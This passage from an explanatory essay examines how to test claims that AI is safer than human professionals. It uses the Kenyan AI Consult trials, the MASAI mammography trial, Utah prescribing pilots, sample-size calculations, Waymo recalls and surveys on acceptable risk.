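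Randomized trials provide the strongest evidence, but researchers have to choose whether to randomize patients, clinicians or whole clinics. Randomizing patients makes the two groups most alike, but a clinician who learns something from the AI with one patient may apply it to the next, who may be in the comparison group. Penda's clinicians seemed to learn from the AI. The share of their visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed at 45–50% in the silent group.

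Randomizing clinicians largely avoids this problem but takes more patients, because patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results. The increase is called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × correlation between patients of the same clinician

Agweyu and colleagues expected about 90 patients per clinician and assumed a design effect of 1.5, so they needed 50% more patients than if they had randomized individual patients. With that many patients per clinician, a correlation of only 0.006 between outcomes of the same clinician's patients produces that increase.

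### Two studies of AI Consult in Kenya

The study by Korom and colleagues ran from January to April 2025 and covered 39,849 visits. Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. OpenAI paid for the research and took part in the analysis. A panel of 108 physicians who did not know about the tool or the study rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits.

After Penda began coaching its clinicians, those with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Based on the published figures, diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with AI Consult and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. The physicians who rated the visits often disagreed, with agreement of only 0.22 to 0.29 out of 1. If their mistakes affected both groups equally, they probably made the AI's benefit look smaller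 than it was.

A more serious concern is that the physicians could judge only what the clinicians wrote. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. Some of the apparent improvement in care could therefore be better note-taking.

The benefit looked larger when AI rated the visits. Ratings by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, showed 22% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, compared with 13% fewer in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because clinicians with AI Consult were already writing notes for a language model to check.

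The first study found no clear benefit to patients. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

Agweyu and colleagues designed the later trial to measure what happened to patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, which covered 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics and included 9,347 patients in its analysis. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

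Physicians again rated the notes written with AI more highly. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval ranging from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but doesn't mention that the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with AI.

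The adjustment probably made such a difference because the two groups drew their patients from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic supplied 585 patients to the comparison group and only 90 to the AI group, while another supplied 401 to the comparison group and 1,088 to the AI group. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment is weak evidence. Assigning half of the clinicians within each clinic to each group, as in the first study, makes such a large imbalance less likely.

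Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, between 13 fewer failures and one more failure per 1,000 patients. They tested GPT-4o, which is much weaker than today's models, so the result doesn't rule out a larger benefit from a newer one.

### The MASAI mammography trial

An AI system can be worth using even if it is no more accurate than people, for example because it saves staff time. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the system is worse than people by more than a set amount, called the margin. Researchers need to choose the margin before they see the results and explain why patients should accept a loss of that size.

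The MASAI trial in Sweden, the largest trial of AI in cancer screening, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and it marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. They are a good measure because other doctors diagnose them later, however the radiologists read the mammogram. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the underlying counts:

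| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers found | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The margin was 20%. There were 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women with two radiologists reading, so AI-supported reading could have had up to about 2.11 and still passed. That would have been 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, in return for a large saving in radiologists' time.

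AI-supported reading had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, or 0.88 times the usual rate, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The top of the interval is below 1.20, the limit set by the 20% margin, so the AI passed. It would have failed with a 15% margin, which is why researchers shouldn't choose the margin after seeing the result. ecancer describes the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but an 18% increase is also within the interval. The trial is good evidence that AI-supported reading isn't much worse on this measure, but not that it is better.

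The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant but hard to interpret, because doctors found 65 more cancers in the AI group, and randomization should give both groups about the same number. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found after the two-year follow-up, and finding them early may have helped those women. Others might never have caused any trouble, and finding those, which is called overdiagnosis, raises measured sensitivity without helping anyone. Chance could also explain part of the gap. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

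Both groups had a false alarm rate of about 1.5%. A radiologist also read every mammogram in the AI group, so the trial doesn't show what the AI would achieve alone.

### What Utah's prescribing pilots can show

Utah is testing AI in medicine with fewer patients and a different kind of check. In October 2026, the state added three pilots, for acne prescriptions, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In the acne pilot, an AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

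These stages are a sensible way to catch serious faults before many people use the system, and they can show how often physicians disagree with the AI. But without a comparison group of patients whose doctors prescribe in the usual way, they can't show whether the AI makes fewer mistakes than doctors do.

Even if an AI had no recorded errors, its true rate of dangerous prescriptions could be as high as about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500, by the same calculation as for fatal crashes. If doctors wrote dangerous acne prescriptions for 0.1% of patients, an AI with no recorded errors after 500 patients could still be writing them six times as often.

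A physician who sees the AI's choice first may also approve a prescription they wouldn't have written. Nolla could test this by having physicians record their own choice for some patients before seeing the AI's.

A comparison group would add little work. Nolla could have doctors prescribe for a random half of the first 500 patients, then give reviewers all the prescriptions in the same format and without names. With 250 patients in each group, the pilot would have a good chance of detecting a fall in unsuitable prescriptions from 10% to 3.5%, but it would still be far too small to compare rates of rare injury.

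The refill pilots need a different comparison. Yesil (2026) says in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* that regulators are allowing automated renewals because of severe clinician shortages. If the alternative is waiting weeks for an appointment, researchers should measure how long patients go without their drugs and what happens to those patients, as well as whether a doctor would have approved the refill.

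### How many patients a trial needs

For a rare outcome, researchers can estimate how many patients they need with a simple formula:

n per group = 7.85 × (p1 + p2) ÷ (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 is the rate without the AI and p2 is the rate with it. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

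The Yale meta-analysis's estimate of 22,165 preventable deaths a year works out at 0.063% of US hospital admissions. If an AI prevented a fifth of those deaths, the rate would fall to 0.0504%:

n per group = 7.85 × (0.00063 + 0.000504) ÷ (0.00063 − 0.000504)² = about 560,000

The next table applies the formula to other outcomes. The first two rates come from the Massachusetts study of 2,809 admissions, and the 0.71% comes from the BMJ analysis.

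| Outcome | Rate without AI | Admissions needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Any preventable adverse event, cut by 20% | 6.8% | 5,200 |
| Serious, life-threatening or fatal preventable event, cut by 20% | 1.0% | 34,000 |
| Preventable death at the BMJ rate, cut by 20% | 0.71% | 50,000 |
| Preventable death at the Yale rate, cut by 20% | 0.063% | 560,000 |
| Death from any cause, if the AI prevents a fifth of preventable deaths at the Yale rate | 2% | 19 million |

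The last row counts all hospital deaths, so no one has to judge which were preventable. But saving the same number of lives would lower the overall death rate only from 2% to 1.987%, and chance variation in the other deaths would hide so small a change. The short formula gives 19.7 million patients per group, and the fuller version, which doesn't assume that deaths are rare, gives 19.3 million. The two groups together would need more patients than all US hospitals admit in a year.

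Choosing the wrong baseline can make a trial too small to reliably detect a real benefit. Suppose researchers believe the 0.71% figure and enroll 50,000 patients per group. If the true rate is 0.063%, they can expect about 32 preventable deaths without the AI and 25 with it. They would have only about a 13% chance of a statistically significant result, and they might wrongly conclude that the AI doesn't work.

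Reviewers' mistakes further increase the number of admissions a trial needs. If reviewers recognize 80% of preventable deaths and wrongly judge 1% of other deaths preventable, the trial at the Yale rate needs about a million admissions per group instead of 560,000. Randomizing by hospital or clinician would increase the number again.

The same arithmetic explains why the second Kenyan trial was inconclusive. Agweyu and colleagues aimed for 9,000 patients because they hoped to halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a 20% cut would have taken about 26,500 patients per group, after allowing for the design effect. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference (Michigan Public).

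### Intermediate outcomes worth using

Few trials can be large enough to count preventable deaths, so most have to measure a more common intermediate outcome. Such an outcome is useful if improving it prevents serious harm and researchers can measure it the same way with and without the AI.

The Nigerian study shows how easily a measure based on written notes can mislead. The physicians who rated both care plans had examined and treated the patients themselves. Academic doctors also rated the plans for 59 of the patients, but only from the written notes.

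The academic doctors found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the AI feedback lowered that by about 16 percentage points. For the same 59 patients, the physicians who had examined them put the improvement at under four points, a difference that could be due to chance. Among all patients with properly blinded ratings, the improvement was less than one point.

Abaluck and colleagues chose those 59 patients because the physicians had seen serious problems or large changes in their plans, so the patients weren't typical. The academic doctors may also have been right. Much of the disagreement was about high blood pressure, and they may have understood its long-term risks better. Or the physicians may have known from meeting the patients that more aggressive treatment wouldn't work.

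Laboratory tests provided a third comparison. After reading the AI's advice, the health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anemia and urinary infections. They didn't identify significantly more of the patients who had any of these conditions.

Some measures are therefore much safer to use than others:

| Intermediate outcome | Worth using? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
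| Serious preventable injuries | Yes | They are close to the harm that matters and far more common than preventable deaths. |
| Missed disease that later tests confirm | Yes | The result doesn't depend on how well the clinician writes notes. |
| Time to treatment | Sometimes | It matters where trials have shown that delay harms patients. |
| Errors that reviewers find in notes | Only with other checks | AI can improve the notes more than the care. |
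| Patients seeking care elsewhere | No | At Penda, patients who got unsuitable drugs were less likely to do this (7.9% compared with 12.3%). |
| Clinicians' opinion of the AI | No | Health workers in Nigeria said it helped them give better care in 95% of visits. |

A trial that uses one of the weaker measures should check it on a random sample of patients, by having an independent doctor examine them or by running laboratory tests. Researchers also need evidence from several trials that tools that improve the measure also reduce deaths or lasting injuries. Showing that patients with more errors die more often isn't enough, because the sickest patients receive the most treatment, which gives staff the most chances to make mistakes.

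Even then, a trial should record every death. A single trial may have too few to analyze, but researchers can combine many trials that count deaths the same way.

### Why the human baseline moves

A human baseline can go out of date even if researchers measured it well, because people work differently once AI is available. Many clinicians now use chatbots on their own, so a comparison group "without AI" may include some who use it. Suppose doctors make errors in 10% of cases, and a hospital's AI tool cuts that to 5%. If 40% of the doctors in the comparison group privately use a chatbot that works equally well, the group's error rate will be 8%. The tool will then appear to cut errors by about 38% instead of 50%.

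Which figure to use depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to know what it would gain by buying the tool should use 38%, because its doctors will go on using chatbots either way. Someone who wants to know whether AI is safer than unaided doctors should use 50%. Trials should therefore ask clinicians in both groups what other AI they use.

AI can also affect the comparison group in less obvious ways. In the second Kenyan trial, a settings error briefly gave some clinicians in that group access to AI Consult. In the first trial, a clinician said better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI".

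People may also become worse at catching errors when they work with an AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when working alone to 39% when they could see the AI's results. If an AI missed 20 cancers, readers would miss about six of them at 71% sensitivity and about 12 at 39%. A hospital that assumed readers would catch the AI's misses as well as they do when working alone would therefore expect about half as many missed cancers as it got.

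The test contained an unusually high share of AI errors, so the effect in practice could be smaller. But in a similar experiment, even very experienced radiologists' accuracy in rating mammograms fell from 82% to 46% when a supposed AI gave them a wrong suggestion. Training may not solve this. In another trial, wrong advice from a chatbot misled physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI.

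The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill after they start using AI comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy at four Polish centers. It measured how often 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when they worked without AI. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterward, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

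Two of the researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior", partly because every doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Sánchez is more cautious. The before-and-after study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients, the season or something else at the centers could have caused the drop. Age matters because patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of an adenoma, according to HMP Global Learning Network. When the researchers adjusted for factors including age and sex, the odds of finding one were still 31% lower after AI arrived. That makes age an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out the others.

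AI might also improve people's skills. The fall in initial red alerts among Penda's clinicians suggests that they had learned to avoid some mistakes before the AI pointed them out, although they may partly have learned to write notes that triggered fewer alerts.

If doctors lose skill after they start using AI, even a perfectly run trial can overstate what AI has achieved. Suppose doctors with AI find adenomas in 30% of examinations. That is 7.6 percentage points above the 22.4% that the Polish doctors managed without AI after its introduction, but only 1.6 points above the 28.4% they managed before it. The larger difference is what patients would lose if the AI stopped working tomorrow, and the smaller one is how much better off they are than before the hospital introduced it.

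For a fair comparison, a hospital has to measure its staff's performance before it introduces AI and keep testing them without it afterward. Withholding a useful AI from real patients could harm them, so it may be better to run the later tests on recorded examinations. Staff would then need to take the same kind of test before the AI is introduced, so that the hospital can compare the scores.

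## Turning a measured difference into a deployment decision

Even a fair comparison doesn't settle whether to deploy an AI system. A hospital or regulator also has to weigh the deaths the system would prevent against the deaths it would cause:

net deaths averted = burden × addressable share × relative reduction − uses × new deaths per use

The relative reduction is the fraction of the addressable deaths that the AI prevents.

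Suppose US hospitals used a hypothetical tool in all 35 million admissions a year. If it could address 25% of preventable deaths and prevented 20% of those, it would avert 5% of all preventable deaths. The table applies that 5% to the two totals from the Yale meta-analysis and the one from the BMJ analysis. The last column uses the same calculation as for fatal crashes and assumes that someone would recognize every death the tool caused.

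| Burden | Deaths averted a year | Break-even: new deaths per million admissions | Admissions without a new death needed for 95% confidence of breaking even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,150 | 358 | 10 | 294,000 |
| 22,165 | 1,108 | 32 | 95,000 |
| 251,454 | 12,573 | 359 | 8,400 |

Inflating the baseline increases the harm an AI is allowed to do by the same proportion. If human error kills 22,165 patients but a company uses a figure of 251,454, the tool can kill 11 times as many patients before it appears to do more harm than good. The inflated figure also makes a much shorter safety test look sufficient.

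A baseline that is too low can instead lead a regulator to reject a tool that would save lives. If the true burden is 61,000, a tool that causes 1,750 deaths a year averts 3,050, but a regulator who believes the burden is 7,150 would reject it.

The break-even point also changes if the averted deaths and the new deaths differ in years of life lost. If each averted death gives a very sick patient two more years, and each new death takes 20 years from a healthier patient, the middle figure falls from 32 per million to about three.

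### Which input decides the answer

None of the four inputs is known exactly, so the calculation should use a range for each. A simple method is to start with a central estimate and change one input at a time. The central estimate here assumes a burden of 22,165 and 15 new deaths per million admissions, which gives a net gain of 583 lives a year. All the ranges except the one for the burden are invented.

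| Input | Low | High | Net deaths averted at the low value | Net deaths averted at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden | 7,150 | 61,000 | −167 | +2,525 |
| Addressable share | 15% | 35% | +140 | +1,027 |
| Relative reduction | 10% | 30% | +29 | +1,137 |
| New deaths per million admissions | 2 | 60 | +1,038 | −992 |

Only the burden and the rate of new deaths can turn the gain into a loss. More research on the addressable share would make the estimate more precise but probably wouldn't change the decision.

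Several inputs could be wrong at once. Combining all the worst values gives a loss of about 2,000 lives and combining all the best gives a gain of about 6,300, a range too wide to guide a decision. Analysts usually run a simulation that draws all the inputs at random many times and counts how often the result is positive. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the inputs are independent, and each estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low, the tool has about a 72% chance of preventing more deaths than it causes. On a logarithmic scale, the rate of new deaths accounts for about 64% of the uncertainty and the burden for about 25%.

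A hospital system with money for one more study should spend it on finding the deaths that the tool causes. It can measure those deaths in its own patients, whereas researchers have argued for more than 25 years about how much harm human error causes.

### One defect at every site

Doctors and an AI system can have the same average error rate but carry very different risks. Doctors mostly make different mistakes at different times, but every copy of an AI system can make the same mistake on the same day. Engineers call this a common cause failure or a correlated failure.

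In two 2026 recalls, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled driving systems had the defect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 systems that might slow down for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 systems that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Seven Waymo cars did so in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May.

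The same uniformity makes repairs faster. On April 20, the day a car encountered the flooded road, Waymo restricted where and when its whole fleet could drive. It began sending out new software for the construction zones on June 16, and every affected car had it by June 29, far sooner than anyone could retrain every human driver. But the repair didn't end the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9.

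Correlated failures also make past data less informative. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) warns that a bad software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before anyone withdrew it. A power cut that darkens traffic signals, or an overloaded phone network, could also affect hundreds of cars at once. A forecast that treats crashes as independent would miss this risk.

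The harm from a defect depends on how many people it reaches before someone notices it. Suppose a faulty update to the hospital tool kills one patient in 10,000, and staff take a week to discover the fault. If every hospital has the update, about 673,000 patients are exposed and about 67 die. If the company first sends it to 1% of hospitals, the expected number of deaths is less than one. A hospital should therefore ask how the company releases updates as well as how many errors the current version makes.

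### Who gains and who loses

A net gain can include a loss for some patients. Suppose the hospital tool works less well for people who speak little English:

| Patients | Admissions | Deaths averted | New deaths | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent in English | 30 million | 1,000 | 200 | +800 |
| Speak little English | 5 million | 108 | 325 | −217 |
| All | 35 million | 1,108 | 525 | +583 |

Hospitals that used the tool only for fluent speakers would save 800 lives instead of 583. Even someone who cares only about the total should therefore calculate the result for each group.

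A deployment can't always exclude the people it would make less safe, since a robotaxi can't avoid streets with pedestrians. Koopman and Widen quote another researcher's example of a driverless car that saves 1,000 occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians. The net gain is 900 lives, but the pedestrians never chose to ride in the car. Koopman and Widen think the public probably wouldn't accept such a trade, especially if the victims were children, road workers or disabled people. One of Waymo's defects put children at particular risk. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

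An average can also include safety gains that don't come from the AI. Koopman and Widen call one version of this a risk subsidy. Suppose ordinary cars have 100 fatal crashes over some distance, and the same cars with automatic emergency brakes have 80. A company adds the brakes and a computer driver, and its cars have 90. It can truthfully call them 10% safer than ordinary cars, but the computer driver raised the number of crashes from 80 to 90.

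Crash rates miss some harm. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) analyzes incidents in which a driverless car responded to uncertainty by slowing or stopping, the standard fallback, and caused trouble for people nearby. A car that blocks a fire engine may have no crash to report, although someone in a burning building could die because of the delay.

### Disasters with no human precedent

Some AI failures would have no human equivalent. Hospitals have no record of every doctor in the country overlooking the same allergy in the same week, so there is no human rate to compare with.

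Testing can't rule out rare catastrophic failures. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* estimated that the test fleets of 2016 would have needed decades or even centuries to drive enough miles to demonstrate ordinary safety. Suppose a tool has a 1% chance each year of a failure that kills 5,000 people. That adds 50 expected deaths a year, but the tool has about a 90% chance of getting through its first ten years without such a failure.

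An analyst can add those 50 deaths to the formula, and the hypothetical hospital tool would still do better, but the 1% would be a guess. Designers can do more by limiting the worst case, for example with staged updates, a quick way to switch the system off, and staff who can do the work without it.

### RAND's model of early deployment

The longest argument over how much safer than people an AI should be has been about driving. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a way to estimate future road deaths under different policies. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves use it to compare allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

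The model takes account of how fast people buy the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much people drive, and whether ordinary cars get safer too. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures they examined:

| | Release at 10% safer | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
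| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release future, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Early release saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures, and in the near term in most of them.

Most of the gain from deploying cars that are 10% safer than humans comes from starting sooner, which gives the cars more time to improve and replace human drivers. The 10% itself accounts for little of the gain. If the cars drove 5% of US miles at that level, they would prevent about 200 of the country's roughly 40,000 road deaths a year. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* similarly argues that a risky mile today makes later miles safer, because engineers correct each mistake for the whole fleet.

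That argument holds only if rapid improvement requires wide deployment, and it may not. As noted earlier, Waymo's cars already appeared much safer than human drivers after 7.1 million driverless miles. If a small fleet can become that safe, there is less reason to sell cars that are only 10% safer, though keeping a much safer system off the road would still lead to more deaths.

The policy would also be hard to carry out. By the earlier calculation, confirming that a fleet has 10% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would take about 35 billion miles, more than 100 times Waymo's total so far. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. She also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cost more lives than waiting would. She thought the right standard was "probably somewhere in between" slightly better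 than average and nearly perfect. Her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, but RAND says this did not influence the report.

### The case for asking more

Koopman and Widen accept that driverless cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but they would also require companies to avoid moving risk onto vulnerable people, follow the industry's own safety standards and prevent driving that would count as negligent in a person. Someone who has driven safely for 40 years is still responsible for running a red light while drunk, and they argue that a good average shouldn't excuse a computer either.

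They also object to exposing today's road users to extra risk for the benefit of future ones. This is a strong objection to releasing cars that are more dangerous than human drivers. It is weaker against cars that are already safer than human drivers, because most road users would benefit immediately, but it still applies to anyone whose own risk goes up.

*AI vs. Human Drivers*, a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, includes the objection that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. The post calls both this objection and the argument for deployment compelling. The comparison with drugs supports careful testing but not a demand for perfection, since regulators approve drugs that kill some patients if the benefits are large enough.

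The average driver is also a low standard for many people. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) used recordings of everyday driving to estimate that a sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver crashes 33% less often than drivers overall. A car that was 10% safer than average would therefore crash about 35% more often than that driver. Most of the recorded crashes were minor, so the gap could differ for deaths.

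### What people say they want

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Americans how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in one. Only 11% would accept a car that was 10% safer than the average driver. This low acceptance is a problem for RAND's projection, because the cars can't save lives or gain experience if people won't ride in them.

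Part of the reason is that people think they drive very well. The median respondent said that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In another of the three studies, the researchers told half of the participants about this bias. Those participants rated their own driving lower and demanded less of human taxi drivers, but they demanded about as much of self-driving cars as before. So distrust of machines seems to matter as well as overconfidence.

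In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked separate groups in China and South Korea whether various risks were acceptable, describing the cars as human-driven to some groups and self-driving to others. For the same share of people to accept the risk of death, self-driving cars had to be about four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75–80% fewer deaths.

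Answers to survey questions about acceptable risk are weak evidence of what people will tolerate. Half of the South Korean participants said the risk of human driving would be acceptable only at about an eighth of its actual level, but people there still drive. Goodall notes that the Chinese survey gave participants US crash rates that were only about a quarter of the real ones. In another survey he reviews, most people wanted a self-driving car to be as safe as drivers in the 95th to 99th percentile. Many drivers never crash, so a car held to the 99th percentile might not be allowed to crash at all.

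Surveys also tend to ask the people who would ride in driverless cars. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites research in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed these cars more favorably than regular drivers did. It also points out that researchers rarely ask how dangerous people find the human drivers around them.

Public opinion can help a company predict demand, but it is a poor way for a regulator to set a safety standard. If a self-driving car is well tested and prevents half of road deaths without endangering any particular group, banning it because people want a fivefold improvement would lead to more deaths. Regulators could instead let people decide whether to ride.

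### When waiting is worth it

Waiting helps if it produces information that changes the decision. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the hospital tool saves a net 1,000 lives a year and a 30% chance that it costs 1,000. Over ten years:

- Never using it saves nobody.
- Using it everywhere and never checking saves 4,000 lives on average.
- Using it in a random half of hospitals for a year, then expanding or withdrawing it according to the results, saves 6,500 on average. That is 200 in the first year and 700 in each of the other nine.

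Testing the tool is worth 2,500 lives here, far more than the 200 lost by withholding it from half of the hospitals for a year. But detecting a net change of 1,000 preventable deaths would take about 12 million admissions in each group, even if reviewers judged every death correctly. The test is also useful only if hospitals would give the tool up after bad results. If they would keep it regardless, the case for smaller trials before they buy it is much stronger.

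The required safety margin should depend on the quality of the evidence. A small measured advantage might be due to chance or to a flawed baseline, so it justifies a limited trial at most. A large advantage that holds up under several reasonable baselines justifies wider use, with continued checks for new harms and for groups that are worse off.

### Ten questions to ask about a claim

1. What does the claim count: errors, injuries, deaths or years of life?
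2. What is the rate per patient, order or mile, and does it cover the setting where people will use the AI?
3. Which people does the claim compare the AI with, and did they have their usual tools, colleagues and checks?
4. Were the AI's cases as difficult as the people's?
5. Did researchers search equally hard for harm on both sides?
6. If reviewers judged the cases, how often did they agree, and did they know the outcome or whether an AI was involved?
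7. If the claim cites a national death toll, how did researchers calculate it, and what share could this AI address?
8. What new harm does the AI cause, and does the benefit survive the worst plausible estimate of it?
9. Who is worse off, and could one defect harm many people before anyone stopped it?
10. Who produced the figures, and can outsiders check them?

The questions apply equally to a claim that an AI is dangerous. In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted by Rivers, called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working.

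The evidence is a count of incidents, and Waymo says the 11 in October and November caused no collisions or injuries. Calculating a rate would require the number of freeway miles driven, and comparing it with human drivers would also require knowing how often they enter closed lanes. A robotaxi company can find these incidents in its cars' records, but a person who strays past the cones and drives out again usually leaves no record. The incidents therefore don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes doesn't show that they are safer there either, because it covers only surface streets.

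The ban is easier to defend on the ninth question. The danger falls mainly on road workers, who gain nothing from the rides. The cars share their software, and three of them entered closed lanes on the same day in November, months after Waymo had updated the whole fleet to fix the problem. These are good reasons to stop freeway trips until Waymo has a better fix, even if its cars turn out to be safer than human drivers on freeways overall.
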